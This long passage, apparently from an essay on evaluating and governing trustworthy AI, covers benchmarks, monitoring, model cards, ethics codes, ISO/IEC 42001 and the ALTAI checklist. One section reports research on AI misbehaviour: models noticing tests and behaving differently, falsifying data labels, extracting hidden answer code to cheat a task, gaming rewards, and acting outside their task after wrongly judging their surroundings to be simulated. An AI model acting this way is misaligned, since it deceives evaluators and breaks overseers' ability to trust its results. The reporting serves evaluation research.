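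Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that any one of them is invalid. Two tests may measure different things that can both reasonably be called bias, and the researchers had to group the benchmarks under broad labels because their creators described them so differently. But a buyer cannot tell from a score labelled "bias" which of those things the provider tested.

### Models that recognise a test

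A language model, unlike a crash barrier, may behave differently during a test. If it detects the test and behaves better because of it, the results don't represent its behaviour in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

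The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's summary (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such counts include only suspicions that a model writes down, so the true rates could be higher.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In its findings for OpenAI's card on GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute notes earlier security incidents in which models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside the scope of their task. These incidents matter for any test that relies on pretence. A model that behaves badly in a simulation may do so only because it has recognised the simulation, or it may do the same to a real company. The institute could not tell which explanation applied to Astra's attacks in its exercises.

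Models sometimes exploit a test's scoring. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure how GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. Evaluators can exclude the cheating they find, but they count any they miss as success.

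### Monitoring after release

No test before release reproduces ordinary use exactly, so providers also need to monitor the system after release. They can log inputs and outputs, compare new cases with the training data, track errors by group and investigate complaints. A system that ranked job applicants well in a tight labour market may do badly in a recession, when the applicants and their CVs change. Monitoring helps meet the robustness requirement. It also supports accountability when the provider reports the harm it finds and somebody has the authority to withdraw the system.

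Monitoring finds failures only after people have suffered them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to get similar information before release. They took past conversations with one model, kept everything up to a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

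When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. In the categories where the researchers could compare methods, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The replies also showed far fewer signs that the model suspected a test, because the prompts were real.

The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcome, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the live environment,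 such as the tools available to the model, and think engineers can reduce them.

An error of that size would be serious in a safety case, but it is known only because Williams and colleagues wrote down a prediction and then checked it. Providers rarely check their other tests in a way that could prove them wrong. Outsiders can copy the method to some extent, because public chat conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions.

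### Where the data come from and who can use them

Many of the faults that tests reveal come from the data. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) cites Amazon, which had realised by 2015 that its experimental recruitment software did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. A system that learns from a company's past hiring decisions will also learn the preferences of the people who made them, even if the records are accurate.

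A basic defence is to keep provenance records of where each dataset came from, when, on what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. If a supplier discovers that a batch of CVs has wrong dates, the developer can find out which versions of the ranking system were trained on that batch and retrain them. These records make a system traceable, so they support transparency as well as privacy and data governance.

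Quality checks look for missing values, wrong labels and duplicates. Duplicates can make test results misleading, because a CV that appears in both the training data and the held-out data is one the system has already seen. Representativeness checks compare the data with the people on whom the deployer will use the system. Even a proportional sample may contain too few members of a small group for a useful test, as with the 15 older applicants in the table, so developers sometimes have to collect extra cases from that group. Quality checks mainly support robustness, while representativeness checks support both robustness and fairness.

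Access and privacy controls limit who can see personal data and for how long. An employer might log each time someone opens a CV and delete files after a fixed period. It might also give the developer copies without names, although an employer, a job title and a graduation year are often enough to identify someone. These controls help meet the privacy requirement but make the others somewhat harder to meet. Williams and colleagues, for example, used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and left out temporary chats and business customers. The failure rates they found are therefore most representative of the conversations that remained, and a company's tests may be least informative about the customers whose data it protects best.

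### Datasheets and model cards

Datasheets and model cards are meant to give buyers access to test results and data records. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains why and how its creators collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and what uses it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's training, evaluation, intended uses and limitations. Both documents support transparency, and they help accountability by giving auditors a starting point.

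*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of what developers write in model cards. It analysed 32,111 cards that developers had posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section of the model card | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded models' cards |
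|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Liang and colleagues used software that identified sections by keyword, so even the sections they counted as present could be poor. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact appeared to come straight from a tool's template. The results that cards did include tended to be averages over the whole test set, which can hide errors in particular groups.

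The researchers also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models whose cards stayed the same. The models had not changed, but users may have had good reason to prefer a model they could understand.

The leading companies now publish far longer documents, but these are still incomplete. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers dozens of tests and has a dated change log, which records, for instance, that the company corrected its results on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration. But the card omits the number of items in one of its tests. Some researchers have recently proposed that developers publish raw results as well as prose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026)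 argues that developers should publish a model's result on each test question, because nobody can otherwise work out what drives a score. Desai and colleagues have released such data for all their benchmarks.

Published benchmark questions can end up in the training data of the next model. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators hold some questions back. Outsiders then cannot inspect those questions, unless the creators give a few people access under an agreement.

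### What tests of a model leave out

Defenders of the engineering view can concede that benchmarks are often poor and that models sometimes detect them, but still argue that testing is the only one of these methods that can show a system to be wrong. A datasheet may reveal that the training data contain few older applicants, and a computed explanation may list "postcode" first. Both are reasons for suspicion, but only a test can establish that the system rejects older applicants who should have passed. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra was of this kind, because it concerned whether the model refused the requests, which a description of OpenAI's safety training could not have established.

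Even weak tests are worth running because a single verified failure refutes a claim that the system never fails, however unrepresentative the test. Showing that the system is good enough is harder, because it requires a suitable sample, a valid measure and a model that behaves normally during the test.

A test result covers only what the testers examined, usually the model on its own. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% assessed technical performance, 30% assessed human-centred aspects and only 15% did both.

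Suppose two employers buy the same system for ranking job applicants, with the same test results. At one, a recruiter reads every application in ranked order. The other automatically rejects everyone outside the top ten. The model makes the same mistakes at both companies, but a recruiter at the first may notice them, while at the second a good applicant ranked eleventh is rejected without anyone checking. Testers could study this by observing recruiters at work, as the experiments on explanations did with other decisions, but they would have to do so at each employer and again whenever the procedure changed. Their results would also depend on the recruiters' training, the time they had for each file and their freedom to disagree with the software, all of which the employer controls.

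## Codes, training, standards and other organisational measures

Before an employer sets rules for its recruiters, the provider's managers and engineers have chosen what the system should predict, which records it learns from, which tests to run and when it is good enough to sell. On the organisational view, a system is only as trustworthy as these choices, which depend on people's incentives, competence and authority to stop a bad release.

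Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate why technical skill is not enough. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recount how the company's software detected official inspections and cut the cars' emissions only during them. Engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and by 2018 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion. Better tests can expose such cheating, but the engineers already knew about it and lacked the authority to stop it.

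Milder versions of this problem are common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give responsible AI (the industry's usual name for work on areas such as fairness, transparency and safety) less priority than other development. Engineers who could test for unfairness build new features instead, or get a few days for work that needs weeks. Competence is a problem too. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

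These findings support the organisational view's diagnosis. Whether codes, courses, committees and certificates cure the problem is harder to establish.

### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct at the company that sells the ranking system might require engineers to report any test that shows a difference between age groups. An engineer who finds such a difference a week before release can cite the rule to a manager who wants to go ahead, and the company has grounds to discipline a manager who ignores it. But publishing a code takes little effort, so an organisation can also adopt one just to look ethical.

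McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, changes decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas.

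The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals. Two of the situations resembled well-known scandals:

| Choice | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
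| Copy data to a personal drive to work at home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) |

Of the 105 professionals, 42 were willing to write the test-evading software, although 100 had said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as the code changing one developer's mind in ten. For the test-evading software, the 95% confidence interval for professionals runs from about 13 percentage points fewer among those with the code to 24 points more. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code added to that message. The paper cites six earlier studies, mostly from other fields, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant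 effect. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university's news service, that keeping a code up to date was still admirable, but asked what else the profession could do.

One possible answer came from the same data. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from cases with known consequences than from a list of principles.

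### Ethics training

Much ethics training already uses cases, which let developers practise noticing a problem and choosing a response before they meet a similar one at work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, says the push for more ethics training is based on the premise that better training leads to more ethical behaviour.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour session built on the seven European requirements. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance at a hospital entrance and, on another trip, drives off with a passenger's medication in the boot. Participants pick out the most serious issues and match each to a requirement. They then choose no more than eight technical or organisational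 measures from a long list, which forces them to set priorities. If time remains, they look for conflicts, such as audit logs that improve accountability but put privacy at risk.

Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions for more than 400 students, engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers, and used them to improve the exercises. For example, they made matching issues to requirements an explicit step because participants found it hard to turn an ethical concern into a practical measure. The pilots did not measure what participants learned.

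*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training on 45 undergraduates in science and engineering. The students discussed a technology in groups that included several language models with different ethical outlooks, while another model moderated. In about 75 minutes, they listed the people the technology might affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, and then looked for problems and solutions. The researchers report a positive influence on ethical sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice that a situation raises an ethical issue. This skill is useful but does not guarantee ethical conduct, since Volkswagen's engineers had it too.

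Surveys can cover more people, but they make it difficult to tell cause from effect. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) examined how training in computing ethics relates to people's attitudes. Training was most clearly linked to a scale called "personal effectiveness" and was not significantly linked to valuing marginalised perspectives. Training may not have caused the higher personal effectiveness scores, because people who already feel able to change things may be more likely to take such a course.

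### Reminders, guidance and better data

Examining the systems that people build afterwards is a more direct way to judge such measures. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them university bootcamp students and 60 of them freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of biographical details found in a job application. The researchers tested the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

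Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had preregistered the plan, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*. It randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions. Three groups got a "dataset of convenience", a sample biased against women.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions |
| Skewed | None | Comparison group |
| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because of lower variance |
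| Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed data | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only a reminder |

The result for reminders depends on the difference between bias and variance. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

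Bias is how far predictions are too high or too low on average, variance is how widely they scatter around that average, and noise is the error that no algorithm could remove. Suppose an algorithm puts women's scores 10 points too low on average. An engineer who takes more care after a reminder may improve accuracy by reducing the scatter, while women's scores stay 10 points too low. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this bias and conclude that the reminder had worked.

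Better data, a technical remedy, therefore reduced bias more than a reminder or written advice did. But about a third of its benefit came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers varied by changing the pass mark and the extra credit. In a company, managers set the incentives and decide whether to pay for representative data, so the result is also evidence that their decisions affect bias.

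Training could help more than the table suggests. The guidance in the experiment was a paper that engineers could ignore. A course with supervised practice might have got more of them to use the method correctly. Most participants were also students doing a graded assignment, without colleagues to consult or a product to defend.

### Diverse teams and stakeholder participation

The European guidelines recommend diverse design teams. In an experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence for one argument in favour of such teams, that people from a disadvantaged group will notice and prevent unfairness to that group. Women, members of minorities, and engineers who did well on a test of implicit gender bias wrote code that was just as biased as everyone else's.

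Diversity helped in another way. Engineers from the same demographic group, and especially of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. If two engineers' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their averaged prediction has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

To use invented figures, averaging two predictions removes 10% of the variance if the correlation is 0.8 and 40% if it is 0.2. As this would suggest, the experiment found that averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. However, the researchers combined predictions from people who had worked separately. A real team usually builds one model after discussion, and a junior member who sees a problem may not speak up or may lose the argument.

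Participants' professions may also matter. In Prégent and Grinbaum's pilot sessions, participants with a legal background quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety. These observations are informal, but they suggest that a team of engineers might take longer to reach some problems that a mixed team would raise at once.

Stakeholder participation extends the same idea to people outside the organisation. An association of carers could tell the provider of the ranking system that a gap in someone's employment history often means they were looking after a relative. Such advice is most useful before the provider decides which facts the system may use. Deng and colleagues found that companies have involved users more often since 2023, but usually late in development and through intermediaries such as user researchers. Outside experts are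 expensive and have little time. The contract workers who label training data could warn of problems early, but many have no way to do so.

### Internal review and audit

Internal review gives people who did not build a system a say in its release. At the software company, a committee might read the test results for the ranking system and ask for more data on older applicants before sales begin. An internal audit checks whether teams followed the company's rules, for example whether they ran the required tests and whether the manager who approved the release had seen the results. Reviewers and auditors need access to unfavourable results and must be able to report to someone other than the project's manager. Reviewers also need the power to delay a release.

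Deng and colleagues report that a growing number of companies have steering committees, oversight boards and internal audits, but that formal review boards remain relatively rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the normal development process. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose organisations use AI in their core business. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

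A company can easily report that it has a review board. The number of releases the board has delayed or changed would be better evidence, although a low number could mean a weak board or careful engineers. Internal reviewers are also employees, which is one reason some people prefer outside audits.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A management-system standard turns such arrangements into requirements that an outsider can check. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, does this for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It follows a cycle familiar from standards on quality and information security:

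- Plan: the organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks and the possible effects on people and society, then select controls and record their reasons for including or leaving out those in the standard's annex.
- Do: staff carry out the plan, apply the controls and keep records.
- Check: the organisation monitors the results and conducts internal audits, and its top management reviews the whole arrangement at planned intervals.
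- Act: staff correct failures, look for their causes and improve the management system, after which the cycle starts again.

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certifying body, whose auditors read its documents, interview staff and check a sample of its records. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with shorter audits during that period.

The certificate applies to the organisation because the standard's requirements apply to the organisation. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum difference between groups. The organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, within the law. For example, one provider of hiring software might investigate whenever its system selects older applicants at less than 90% of the rate for younger ones, while another might investigate only below 60%. Both could obtain a certificate if they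 documented, justified and acted on their limits. The certificate may cover only some of a company's products or offices, so a buyer needs to read its stated scope.

This design makes sense because a provider may update its software every week, and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. A sound procedure for testing each update is more useful over time than a single good result. But a buyer who wants to know how the current version treats older applicants still needs the test results.

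McCormack and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42001 as high-level guidance for complying with the EU AI Act, but their interviews dealt with existing standards, such as the one for information security. Eleven of the 15 interviewees thought that organisations rely too much on good faith and assumptions. Two reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance, and three said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed real-time technical assessment. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks, so the numbers do not show how common these opinions are. The study also did not test whether certified organisations produce better systems.

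### Trust marks and the OECD catalogue

A trust mark is a label that an organisation may display if it meets a scheme's criteria. Buyers cannot easily tell a careful provider from a careless one, so they may choose the cheaper. In theory, a mark that only careful providers can earn lets buyers tell the two apart, so good practice helps sales. This works only if the mark is hard to get without being careful and buyers know what it covers.

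*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. On 17 July 2025 it listed 938 tools, of which 24 were marks. The marks concentrated on the late stages of a system's life, when developers validate a finished model or monitor it in use. Few dealt with planning and design or with data collection. By the late stages, a provider may have built a fault into the system that is expensive to remove. Cowgill and colleagues' finding that skewed data caused most of the bias suggests that the shortage of marks for the early stages is a serious gap.

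The OECD also sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational ones, and the educational ones were the least common. Papademas and colleagues conclude that organisations have invested too little in training. The catalogue cannot fully support this conclusion, because it lists published tools and would probably omit a company's internal course or mentoring scheme. The researchers adopted the OECD's categories without checking them, and caution that the catalogue's selection of tools may be biased. Their counts cover the tools available and don't measure how widely each is used.

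### What helps and hinders companies

Studies of practitioners give a better idea of what companies do. According to Deng and colleagues, fairness testing before 2022 usually depended on individual enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have more often found regular procedures and specialist staff. Some employees' performance targets have also come to include good documentation, which gives them an incentive that published principles do not provide.

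Pressure from laws and customers seems to be the most effective. In many of the studies, practitioners won their managers' support by pointing to existing or expected regulation. In others, the work made more progress once customers asked for explainable systems. Appeals to long-term profit and reputation also helped, but some practitioners thought these led to superficial work. Mentors, colleagues and communities within the company helped people learn on the job.

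Lack of time, money and staff was the most common obstacle, and it was worse at start-ups. More than 100 studies describe the available guidance or tools as too abstract or general for the work at hand. For example, an engineer cannot work out from an instruction to "ensure fairness" how to handle an applicant's missing employment dates.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend tools that fit into existing ways of working, because busy developers will otherwise ignore them. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) point out that some tools can succeed only if those ways of working change. If engineers have only two days to test a system, a tool that produces a fairness report in that time may make matters worse by making the schedule look reasonable.

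Organisations can also adopt new procedures without changing their decisions. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with the compliance departments that American employers created in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts accepted these departments' procedures as evidence of diligence even where the employers' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues warn that the same may be happening with AI committees and documentation.

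### Slow change and the evidence for it

Defenders of organisational measures can reasonably reply to the disappointing experiments that nobody expects a few minutes with a code of ethics to change a person's conduct. A code works, if it does, because managers cite it for years, promote people who follow it and protect those who refuse to break it. Training may likewise matter little until enough colleagues have had it for a concern about fairness to seem normal in a meeting. One-off experiments on individuals can't measure these changes.

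There is some evidence of such change. Deng and colleagues discuss a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But this was their impression, and over the same years the EU was negotiating the AI Act and ChatGPT appeared, so the shift may have little to do with codes or training. Awareness also does not guarantee ethical conduct, as shown by the professionals who valued ethical behaviour but agreed to write test-evading software.

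Better studies are rare. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including software, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most evaluations tested whether people found a tool easy to use, typically with few participants, who often worked alone. Only four publications directly discussed whether the tool was effective, meaning whether it changed how people develop AI or what they produce. The researchers chose the tools for variety in 2022, so the proportion may not hold for all tools. But the more recent review by Deng and colleagues found the same gap, with 106 studies based on interviews and only two on controlled experiments.

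Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education and medicine, where researchers also have to evaluate measures in busy institutions that keep changing. A company that wants to train all its teams could do so in a random order over two years. The teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and researchers could calculate the effect as a difference in differences:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

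Here $T$ is the average result for trained teams and $C$ the average for teams still waiting for training. The result should be a feature of the teams' products, such as the difference in hiring software's error rates between older and younger applicants. Suppose this gap falls from 9 to 5 percentage points in the trained teams' products and from 8 to 6 in the others. The estimated effect of the training is −4 − (−2) = −2 points. A before-and-after comparison of the trained teams alone would have given an estimate of −4 points, which is twice as large.

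Because colleagues share a culture, researchers would have to assign whole teams to training. A company with 2,000 employees in 20 teams provides only 20 units to compare, so a convincing trial would probably need several companies. Staff who move between teams during the trial would make the comparison less reliable. Internal review would be easier to test. A company could plant known faults in some of the systems it submits for review, such as a scoring rule that penalises career gaps, and count how many the reviewers find and how many releases they stop.

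## The case for self-assessment lists and how the European list works

Few organisations could run a trial like that. An employer with 80 staff that buys software to rank job applicants probably has no test laboratory or review board, and perhaps nobody there has read the European guidelines. Supporters of structured self-assessment think such an employer can still make progress by working through a common list of questions. Its staff find out which measures they have and lack, and can then decide what to do first.

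A list also brings together measures that different people usually handle. ALTAI's questions on fairness cover both technical methods (metrics and tests for specific groups) and organisational ones (awareness training for developers and a channel for reporting bias). A data scientist or personnel manager working alone might think only of the measures in their own field.

Most organisations can afford self-assessment. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023), a review of ALTAI, describes self-assessment as simple, cheap and easy to carry out. Partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, also found ALTAI easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. The main expense is staff time. If six people spend two days each on the questions, the organisation pays for 12 days of work. Putting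 missing measures in place can cost far more than the assessment.

### From the 2019 draft to ALTAI

The experts published the first list untested. Its pilot began in June 2019 at a Brussels meeting of the AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for people interested in AI policy. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019).

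Participants could fill in one of two questionnaires, one for technical readers and one for non-technical readers, or post examples of good practice on the forum. The experts also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. In total, more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

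Their comments concerned the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the changes that followed. The experts shortened the list, removed overlaps and separated legal obligations from recommendations. They added jumps, so that some answers determine which question comes next. They also cut down on adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways, but several remain. The list still includes questions about whether the organisation has "adequate" logging practices and a "proper" procedure for results in which the system has low confidence.

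The pilot also influenced the debate on legislation. According to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a key result of the feedback was that existing law already reflected some of the requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The pilot was a limited test of the list itself. Questionnaires, interviews and forum posts can show whether people find a question clear or useful, but not whether two teams would give the same answers about the same system, or whether those answers would be right.

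### How the tool works

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020 as a document and as an interactive website built by researchers at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland. The document advises organisations to begin with a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. Its sample questions cover discrimination, the rights of children, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. The provider of the job-ranking system would consider whether its software could disadvantage applicants on grounds such as age, sex, disability or ethnic origin, and whether it has procedures for detecting and correcting this.

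The next step is to assemble a mixed team, because nobody can answer all the questions alone. The experts suggest developers, data scientists, buyers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. Some of them may come from outside the organisation. For example, a data scientist can explain how the system calculates its scores, but only a recruiter knows whether there is time to read the CVs at the bottom of the ranking.

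The team then works through more than 60 main questions in seven sections, one for each requirement. Many questions have follow-ups. For instance, one asking whether people might rely too much on the system leads to another about procedures to prevent this. The branching saves time but makes the first answer important, since a team that sees no risk of overreliance has no reason to consider the follow-up. Organisations may leave out questions that do not apply to their system or add their own.

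The website colour-codes the questions by purpose. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, answers to questions on a white background describe the system, and answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations. In the red passages, the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement.

At the end, the tool produces a list of recommendations and a radar diagram. The diagram has seven axes, one for each requirement, and higher scores are further from the centre. Lines join the seven points, so a weak requirement appears as a dent in the shape. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the scores, or what the tool does with answers typed as text.

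A low score does not always lead to a recommendation. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes an assessment in which two requirements scored lower than the rest, but the tool made no recommendations for them. This may be because the recommendations depend on the blue questions, while the organisation rates its compliance in the red ones.

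In a disclaimer accompanying the results, the experts say they do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for damage caused by relying on it. They describe the diagram as the organisation's own assessment, meant solely to help it find areas for improvement, and only the organisation can see the results. A provider that prints the diagram in a sales brochure is therefore using it for a purpose the experts did not intend.

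### Three answers about a job-ranking system

Suppose the provider of the ranking system answers honestly. The table paraphrases three of ALTAI's questions and gives invented answers.

| Question | Provider's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Could users rely on the system too much, and are there procedures to prevent this? | Yes to both. A message on the screen reminds recruiters to read each CV. | Whether recruiters read the CVs |
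| Have the people who oversee the system had specific training for this? | Yes. They watch a one-hour video. | Whether they can recognise a bad ranking and have the authority to change it |
| Are there metrics for testing the chosen definition of fairness? | Yes. The provider compares selection rates by age group every month. | What the rates are, and whether the difference is acceptable |

Each answer records that a measure exists but not whether it is sufficient. In the third case, the provider might find that its system selects 30 of every 100 older applicants and 33 of every 100 younger ones, a ratio of 0.91. A competitor's system might select 15 and 33, a ratio of 0.45. Both companies can truthfully answer yes because both measure fairness.

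The wording can also leave out people affected by a system. One of the two questions on explainability is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to "the users". In hiring, this most naturally means the recruiters, and ALTAI has a different word, "subjects", for the people whom a system affects. A provider could therefore answer yes if it gave recruiters a chart of SHAP scores but gave rejected applicants no explanation. The introduction to these questions states that affected people should, as far as possible, understand a decision well enough to contest it, but a hurried team might read only the question.

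It is reasonable to ask whether measures exist, because no expert group could set one acceptable error rate for recruitment software, medical scanners and chatbots. A "no" is also informative, since a provider without any fairness metric cannot know how its system treats older applicants. A list can therefore be useful for finding gaps, even though a full set of "yes" answers proves little.

### What practitioners want from a checklist

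*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how lists might help at work. The researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists, designers and software engineers. After 14 interviews, they held 27 workshops in which participants marked which items on a draft would be easy or difficult and suggested changes. In the second round, participants also discussed storyboards of how a team might use the list.

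The practitioners' accounts support the most basic argument for lists, that they prevent omissions. Many participants were afraid of missing some kind of harm because they did not know what to look for. People at their companies often discovered unfairness by chance, for example when an engineer noticed a problem and mentioned it to colleagues. A list makes somebody look for problems that nobody has noticed yet.

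The checklist can also start the discussion earlier. It begins at the stage the researchers call "envision", when a team decides what a system is for and considers whom it might harm. At that point, the team can still change its plans without rebuilding and retesting a model.

One argument for checklists is that they make it easier for staff to object. Participants reported that people who raised concerns about fairness risked seeming obstructive, and some feared for their careers. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to speak up. When a test for age bias is on an official list, the engineer who asks for it is following procedure. Participants had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Teams at one company at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later held releases back until they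 had fixed the problems.

A checklist might succeed where a code of conduct fails because it requires an answer about a particular product, and someone can ask to see that answer before the release. McNamara and colleagues found that reading a code of ethics beforehand had no significant effect on developers' decisions.

The participants thought a list would work only if it fit into a team's existing routine, with items due when work already pauses. The researchers therefore arranged theirs by stage of development. ALTAI is arranged by requirement, so a team planning a new system has to search all seven sections for the questions that matter at that point. The participants also thought teams would need to adapt the list to their product, which ALTAI allows, though it takes work. In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues note that general-purpose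 resources can lack the relevance or detail that practitioners need.

Support from senior managers mattered too, as did templates and worked examples. Even with such help, most participants expected trouble with items that involved consulting a wide range of affected people, and several expected trouble with monitoring fairness after release. Their teams already tracked a product's speed and revenue but had no process for tracking its fairness.

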